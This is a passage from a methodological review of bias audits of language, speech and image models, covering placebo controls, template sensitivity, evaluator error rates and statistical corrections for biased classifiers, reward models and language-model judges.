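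Some other results are evidence against that claim. Two rewordings of the instructions barely changed the rating gap between Black and white applicants. One of them at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but Vohra and Ravikiran then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications in this part of the study. This careless selection had produced a larger apparent bias than any from the models themselves. When the same applications were compared, the effect was −0.01 points.

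When four otherwise identical applications carried names suggesting four different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked the applications equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. Without this second comparison, a placebo control, an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the models recognised a test of racial bias and hid their preferences.

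Vohra and Ravikiran agree with Yang and colleagues that an audit needs to measure its own side effects, and both studies find few demographic effects that stand out. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and found no effect on the average gap between groups, while Yang and colleagues reworded the case and found that 14.1% of answers changed. Both results can be right, because many individual answers can change without moving the average.

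Gan and colleagues tested how best to allocate a fixed number of requests. They compared estimates of a model's bias score with the score's average over 18 combinations of task, role and other conditions. Estimates from a single template were off by an average of 10.6 points, while estimates from the same number of requests spread at random over all the conditions were off by 1.9.

### From templates to natural wording

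Some biases persist when prompts are reworded. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into thousands of sentences and had 16 models classify them. Their baseline for each name is the average score of all the names inserted into the same sentence, including that name, which largely cancels the sentence's own influence. Far-right politicians scored below average and Western countries above it, and the direction of these biases was the same across four prompt formats. Scores from artificial sentences also correlated strongly with scores from real news and social media.

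Scores that correlate strongly keep much the same order, but their size can still differ. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured the distance between a model's internal representations of two groups, such as sentences about young and elderly employees, relative to the spread within each group. They found that the size of this distance depends heavily on the template. The distance measures what the model encodes, which may not match any bias in its output.

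A language model then paraphrased the template sentences into more natural ones. In two GPT-2 models, the separation fell to between 40% and 57% of its original value. In Qwen2.5-7B, the only recent model tested with paraphrases, it fell to between 24% and 38%, so the paper's summary of "roughly half" understates the drop for that model. A simple classifier could still tell the groups apart almost perfectly in every case, so an auditor who checked only whether the groups were distinguishable would have missed the change.

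The comparison uses 208 pairs of sentences, because most paraphrases failed a strict check that they still named the group. The paraphrases that passed may be closer to the templates than ordinary writing is. If so, the true drop would be larger.

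## When the evaluator is biased

The split into inherent and prompt-induced bias assumed an evaluator that labels every output correctly. Two numbers describe how far a real evaluator falls short. In a speech audit, let a be the share of female voices that the evaluator labels female, and b the share of male voices that it labels female by mistake. "Female" here means that most listeners would call the voice female. A perfect evaluator has a = 1 and b = 0. If a fraction p of the voices are female, the evaluator reports

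observed share = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p

The same equation works for toxic texts, white faces or anything else that an evaluator sorts into two groups.

### Equal errors shrink an effect

If a and b are the same in both conditions, subtracting the control's observed share from the prompt's gives

observed difference = (a − b) × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the true share under the prompt and p₀ the true share under the control. The constant b cancels. The factor a − b is at most 1, so the evaluator understates the effect, but it gets the direction right as long as it does better than guessing.

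Suppose a classifier recognises every female voice but also labels one in ten male voices female. If the true female share is 50% under the control and 30% under the prompt, the classifier reports 55% and 37%. The difference is 18 points, only slightly below the true 20. But an auditor who compares the control with an equal split will find an inherent bias of 5 points that doesn't exist. Subtracting the control reduces the classifier's error in the estimate of the prompt's effect, but not in the estimate of the model's default.

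The evaluator's errors distort changes in log-odds more than changes in percentage points. An evaluator with a = 0.97 and b = 0.03 reports at most 97% female on average, even if every voice is female. Suppose a prompt raises the true share of female voices from 90% to 98%. The evaluator reports 87.6% and 95.1%, so the measured change is 7.5 percentage points instead of 8, but the measured change in log-odds is 1.01 instead of 1.69.

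### Unequal errors can create an effect

An evaluator has differential error if a or b changes between the control and the condition under study. Suppose that "Act like a manager" leaves the number of women unchanged but makes them speak in a lower pitch, and that the classifier then mistakes more of them for men:

| Condition | True female share | a | b | Observed female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
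| Control | 50% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 50% |
| "Act like a manager" | 50% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 44% |

The audit finds a six-point shift towards men that does not exist. With 1,000 recordings in each condition, the difference would be significant in a chi-square test, and collecting more recordings would only make the false result look more certain. The same bias can also hide a real effect. If the prompt had raised the true share to 57%, the classifier's estimate would have been 50% in both conditions.

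With subscripts for the two conditions, the full expression is

observed difference = (a₀ − b₀) × (p₁ − p₀) + (a₁ − a₀) × p₁ + (b₁ − b₀) × (1 − p₁)

The first term is the real effect, shrunk as before. The other two are false effects, one from the change in how often the evaluator labels women correctly and one from the change in how often it mislabels men (b). Which of them matters more depends on the share of women among the voices. If a prompt yields almost only women, a change in b has little effect.

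### What the three speech controls can separate

Kuan and Lee recognised that their voice classifier might be biased, and wrote that their three control groups help to distinguish its biases from the effects of the prompts. This works if the classifier makes the same mistakes on manager voices as on control voices, because the mistakes then cancel and the difference between the two conditions is due to the prompt. But the controls can't show that the mistakes are the same.

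Control groups also can't show whether a skewed default comes from the generator or the classifier. The 75.7% female share under the empty prompt could come from a generator that produces 75.7% female voices and a perfect classifier, or from a generator that produces an even split and a classifier that labels 97% of female voices and 54% of male voices as female. Running more controls doesn't help, because each one adds its own unknown true share. Three control groups give three observed shares but leave five unknowns, the three true shares and the classifier's two error rates, even if those error rates are the same in every group.

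Kuan and Lee attribute the default to the speech models themselves. They are very probably correct, but the evidence comes from a listening test, not from the control groups.

### Human checks on the voice classifier

The test used 100 recordings from each of the four models, all made without a style prompt. Three people listened to all 400 and labeled each voice female or male. The classifier disagreed with the majority on nine recordings, so it matched the majority label 97.75% of the time. The paper reports 97.8% as the rate at which the three listeners agreed with one another. This equals the classifier's rate after rounding, so the paper may have mislabeled the figure.

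Rearranging the equation for the observed share gives a correction:

p = (observed share − b)/(a − b)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way of estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the listening test, the classifier labelled 173 of 178 female voices female (a = 0.972) and 4 of 222 male voices female (b = 0.018). For the default of Parler-TTS Large v1, this gives

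p = (0.757 − 0.018)/(0.972 − 0.018) = 0.775

It is not entirely clear from the layout of the published table which of its margins represents the listeners. The other reading gives 76.9%. Either way, the correction changes the default by at most about two percentage points, which is less than the margin of error for 500 recordings. Most of the voices this model produces without instructions do sound female to people. However, the error rates pool four models, and all nine mistakes could have come from one of them.

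However, none of the 400 recordings came from an occupation prompt, so the listening test measures a and b only under the empty prompt. Differential error depends on how a and b change with the prompt. A classifier can be very accurate on the default voices and less accurate on the voices a model produces for "Act like a fisherman".

We can still calculate how inaccurate the classifier would have to be to explain the results by itself. Suppose that "fisherman", "nurse" and "manager" had no effect on Large v1, so that 77.5% of its voices were female in each case. With b still at 0.018, the classifier would have had to miss 87% of the women to report 10.4% for "fisherman". To report 99.4% for "nurse", it would have had to mislabel nearly every man. Neither error rate is believable. The result for "manager" is less secure, because a classifier that missed 22% of the women, instead of 3%, would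 report the observed 61.2% without any change in the voices. That would be a steep decline in accuracy, but nobody has checked those recordings.

For *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues audited a random sample of 1,330 clips made with prompts about status, careers and personality, and found that the classifier agreed with human perception 95% of the time. This is better evidence for an audit of prompts than the 400 default clips. It is also a little worrying, because the 5% disagreement rate is about twice the rate in the listening test, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The prompts may not be the cause, since two of the four models and the human judges were also different.

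Chen and colleagues also give only a single figure for all conditions, which is the bigger limitation. Their design has 133 descriptors and descriptor combinations, which leaves about ten audited clips for each. If the classifier made no mistakes on ten clips, its true error rate in that condition could still be as high as 31%. The single figure also doesn't show whether the classifier more often mistook women for men or men for women, so it can't be used to estimate a and b.

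#### Voices that the classifier calls children

The studies handle the classifier's third label, "child", differently. Kuan and Lee disregarded the clips that received it. In their later steering study, Chen and colleagues compared only the classifier's scores for "female" and "male", so they counted any voice it would have labelled "child" as female or male.

The handling of clips labelled "child" matters if one condition produces many of them. Suppose the classifier labels 300 of 500 "nursery teacher" clips female, 150 male and 50 child. Dropping the child clips gives a female share of 66.7%. Assigning each one to the gender with the higher score gives 70% if all 50 score higher for "female" than for "male". Kuan and Lee saw hardly any child labels, so the difference is probably negligible in their data, but it could be larger with a prompt that asks for a youthful or excited voice.

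Chen and colleagues also counted borderline voices, which the classifier rated as 40% to 60% likely to be female. On average these made up 2.7% of the output before steering and 3.4% after it. So the even split after steering comes from a mixture of voices that the classifier rated as clearly female or clearly male. But the researchers also used this classifier to tune the strength of the steering. If it is biased towards one gender on steered voices, the tuning will have compensated for that bias, and the final score won't reveal it because it comes from the same classifier.

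All three speech studies rely on the same publicly available classifier, which was trained on recordings of real people. When their results agree, it may be because they share the classifier's mistakes.

### When the evaluator can read the identity

Speech audits have a major advantage over text audits because the classifier never receives the style prompt and the spoken sentences are the same in every condition. It can therefore react to the word "nurse" only through the voice. In a text audit, the outputs often contain the words that define the condition. For example, a text about a Muslim woman mentions Islam, while a text about "a person" doesn't. A toxicity classifier or a language model acting as judge may respond to that word regardless of the rest of the text, so text audits are prone to differential error, in which the evaluator's errors vary by condition.

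Researchers have known about the problem for years. Garg and colleagues, for example, penalised toxicity classifiers in 2019 for scoring a comment differently after someone swapped a word that named a group. Audits of generated text nevertheless went on using off-the-shelf classifiers. Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 how much this could matter. They scored the same GPT-3 texts with two toxicity tools and divided the average for texts about women by the average for texts about men:

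| Prompts and settings | Detoxify | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia openings, temperature 1.0, 10 tokens | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia openings, temperature 0.6, 30 tokens | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| Short templates, temperature 1.0, 10 tokens | 1.22 | 1.30 |

On the Wikipedia openings, one tool rated the texts about women far more toxic and the other rated them less toxic. Both tools scored the same texts, so GPT-3 can't have caused the disagreement. The tools roughly agreed on the short templates, so an auditor who checked them only on those would have missed the disagreement on the Wikipedia openings. Akyürek and colleagues also scored each prompt together with its completion, because tools of this kind handle fragments badly. The scored text therefore included the identity words in the prompt, even when the model never repeated them.

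#### Reward models

A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers to a question. Developers use these models to train chatbots, and researchers use them as a quick measure of quality. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on who appears to be speaking. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on votes from a legal-advice forum, then showed it two copies of an answer that differed only in the opening sentence.

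| Preferred copy | Other copy | How often |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | No opening sentence | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | No opening sentence | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |

If an auditor used the empty version as the control and this reward model as the evaluator, identical answers would seem much better when the speaker is a woman. Much of the difference probably comes from having any opening sentence of this type, because "I am a man" scores nearly as high. An opening such as "I am a person" would have been a useful third control.

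A tiny bonus would decide every comparison between otherwise identical texts, so a preference rate of 98.8% need not mean a large difference in score. Kumar and colleagues therefore also compared good answers with worse ones. The model normally agreed with forum users' preferences 79% of the time. This fell to 61% when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman", so the bonus was often large enough to outweigh quality. Accuracy barely changed when both answers began that way. The reward model would therefore seem about equally accurate if tested separately with and without the phrase, but its scores would still give a badly wrong comparison between the two conditions.

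Kumar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in all seven model architectures that they tested. The direction of the bias differs between evaluators, though. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the demographic information in the question and scored the same answer under both versions, using only answers without demographic words. The reward model Skywork scored the answer higher under the white version than the Black version in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male version than the female version in 73.8%. The model in the legal-advice test had instead preferred "I am black" to "I am white" and "I am a woman" to "I am a man". An auditor therefore can't guess the direction of an evaluator's bias and adjust for it.

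The size of the lean also depended on where the answer came from:

| Answers written for | Average extra reward under the white or male version |
|---|---|
| White version | 0.331 |
| Black version | 0.153 |
| Male version | 0.379 |
| Female version | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split these figures into a constant of about 0.24 in favour of the white and male versions of the question, and a bonus of 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) when an answer is scored under the version it was written for. Comparing answers under the same version removes the constant. The bonus is harder to remove because it reflects a preference for answers that suit the group in the question, even though these questions should have had the same answer for everyone.

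#### Language models as judges

The evidence on language-model judges is more mixed. In a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge scored identical documents whose filenames named different authors. Attributing a document to a chatbot lowered its score by 0.239 compared with attributing it to a human (standard error 0.066). The pilot doesn't show an effect of gender or ethnicity, but it does show that information in a filename can affect a judge's score. An auditor who saves outputs under names such as "nurse_017" and passes the files to a judge reveals which condition each one comes from.

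*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels about the author to texts and measured how the judges' verdicts changed. Gender labels had almost no effect, and ethnicity labels had small effects that went in different directions for different judges. Labels giving the author's age or education often had large effects, up to 74% in one model. The judges almost never mentioned age when explaining their verdicts. A few mentioned ethnicity, even though it hadn't consistently changed their verdicts. Reading the explanations therefore can't replace swapping the label and comparing the verdicts.

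The weak effect of gender is good news for audits, but it may depend on how the judge's preference is measured. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports an audit of nine language models as peer reviewers, which found a strong bias towards prestigious institutions and smaller gender effects that varied between models. Biases that seemed weak in the final ratings were clearer in the probabilities that the models gave to each possible rating. For example, a judge may give both groups 7 out of 10 but assign a higher probability to 8 for one of them.

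Subtracting a control requires a judge's errors to be equal across conditions, and these results make that unsafe to assume. They don't, however, support assuming that any particular judge is biased by gender.

### Faces and skin tones

An evaluator of images usually sees the whole scene as well as the person. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score how good an image is or how well it fits a caption, using matched sets of images that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. Two scorers, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of white people highest. Another, VQAScore, ranked images of white people above those of Black people when the caption was positive and below them when it was negative. For captions naming an occupation, the scores also followed the share of women in that occupation in American labour statistics,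 so a scorer could give a picture of a male nurse a low score for the caption "a nurse".

These programs score quality and fit, so the results don't give error rates for programs that label race or gender. But the results show that a caption's content can interact with the person's appearance, and a labelling program based on similar technology may have the same weakness.

The error equation can also put a bound on how much a face classifier's mistakes could have changed a result. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the faces in Balestri's image audit White. If it recognised every White face but also labelled half of all other faces White, the true share would still be 92.8%. Only a far worse classifier could produce that result from a varied set of faces. When two conditions differ by only a few points, however, the same reasoning doesn't rule out classifier error as the explanation.

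Lighting can also bias skin-tone measurements. A generator may draw a fisherman outdoors in bright sun and "a person" in a dim studio. A program that estimates skin tone from pixel colour could then report a difference between two groups of people with the same complexion.

### Measuring the errors in every condition

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample from each condition without knowing which prompt produced it. This is cheap for speech. Kuan and Lee paid each listener $18 for 400 clips, about an hour's work. At that rate, one listener could check 100 clips for each of their 436 combinations of occupation and model in 109 hours, for less than $2,000.

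With 100 female voices in each condition, this check would clearly show a large fall in a, such as from 97% to 85%, but not a small one, such as from 97% to 94%. Blinding is also much harder for text. Even if the auditor masks names and pronouns, a story may still reveal who it is about, and human readers have their own stereotypes.

#### Correcting a noisy judge

An auditor who has human labels can estimate a and b and apply the correction. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in a and b. (This is a different Lee from the co-author of the speech audit.) The margin depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge flags 90% of toxic texts and 30% of harmless ones, and the auditor has human labels for 100 texts of each kind. If the corrected share of toxic texts is one third,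 its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, even if the judge has labelled a million texts. The difference between two such shares, each corrected with its own human labels, has a margin of about 15 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases differs between the human-labelled sample and the outputs under test. It is therefore not a problem that 45% of the voices in the listening test were female, compared with about 76% for Large v1. But the error rates must be the same in both, and an auditor who estimates them under the control and applies them to every prompt assumes that they are.

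*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. The correction divides by a − b, so it also enlarges any false effect. The six-point shift in the manager example becomes 6.4 points with the voice classifier, whose a − b under the control is 0.94. With a judge whose a − b is 0.3, a false shift of six points would become 20. In Fiedler's simulations with a judge of that quality, sharing error rates between two models could give a worse estimate than no correction.

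It also happened with real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Fiedler compared their marks with the correct answers:

| Judge | a − b for Gemma 3's answers | a − b for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large could hardly distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. When a comparison on these questions used the same error rates for both models, it gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends estimating a − b separately for each model and publishing the values. The equivalent in a bias audit is to publish the values for each prompt and each control. Failing to find a difference between these values doesn't prove they are equal, especially with small samples.

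Fiedler's simulations favour another method, which needs human labels in every condition and never divides by a − b. In its simplest form, the auditor takes the evaluator's share for a condition and adds the average gap between people and the evaluator on a sample from that condition. Suppose the classifier labels 61% of the manager voices female. People listen to a separate random sample of 100 and hear 64 women, while the classifier labels 58 of those 100 female. The estimate is

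61% + (64% − 58%) = 67%

The full version, PPI++, gives the classifier less weight when its labels predict people's judgments poorly. Because each condition is adjusted separately, differential error no longer biases the comparison, although a small sample still leaves a wide margin of error.

#### A second evaluator and matched samples

If human labels are too expensive, the auditor can run a second evaluator with different training. Akyürek and colleagues used two toxicity tools, and the disagreement between them would have stopped anyone from trusting either result. But disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, and agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fiedler's two judges came from different developers, yet both were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, so using the second might only have confirmed the first one's mistake.

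Demir and colleagues used three language models from different developers to judge whether answers treated groups alike, and took the median score. The median limits the influence of one unusual judge but doesn't remove any bias they share. They also told the judges which group each question named and asked them to imagine the other version of the question. The judges needed this to look for stereotypes, but it meant they were not blinded to the group.

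Before using the evaluator on the generator's outputs, an auditor can also test it on material whose correct labels are known. For speech, men and women could read the audit's sentences in a range of pitches and styles, including those that the occupation prompts tend to produce. For text, people could write matched passages that differ only in the group they mention. If the evaluator scores these passages differently, it is reacting to the mention of the group. Such tests are less informative when the material differs from the generator's outputs, since a classifier that labels recordings of real speakers accurately may still mislabel synthetic voices.

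The generator's own outputs can also serve as matched samples. Demir and colleagues compare answers written for a woman with answers written for a man by rewriting the second set to refer to a woman, then scoring both sets under the woman's version of the question. A constant preference for one version of the question then affects both sets equally and cancels out. Their rewriting program swaps listed words such as "she" and "he", but doesn't change names or indirect cues. It also changes words that refer to other people in the answer, so "his advice to his son" becomes "her advice to her daughter". This kind of swap also requires every word to have a counterpart, so it works for "woman" but not for "manager".
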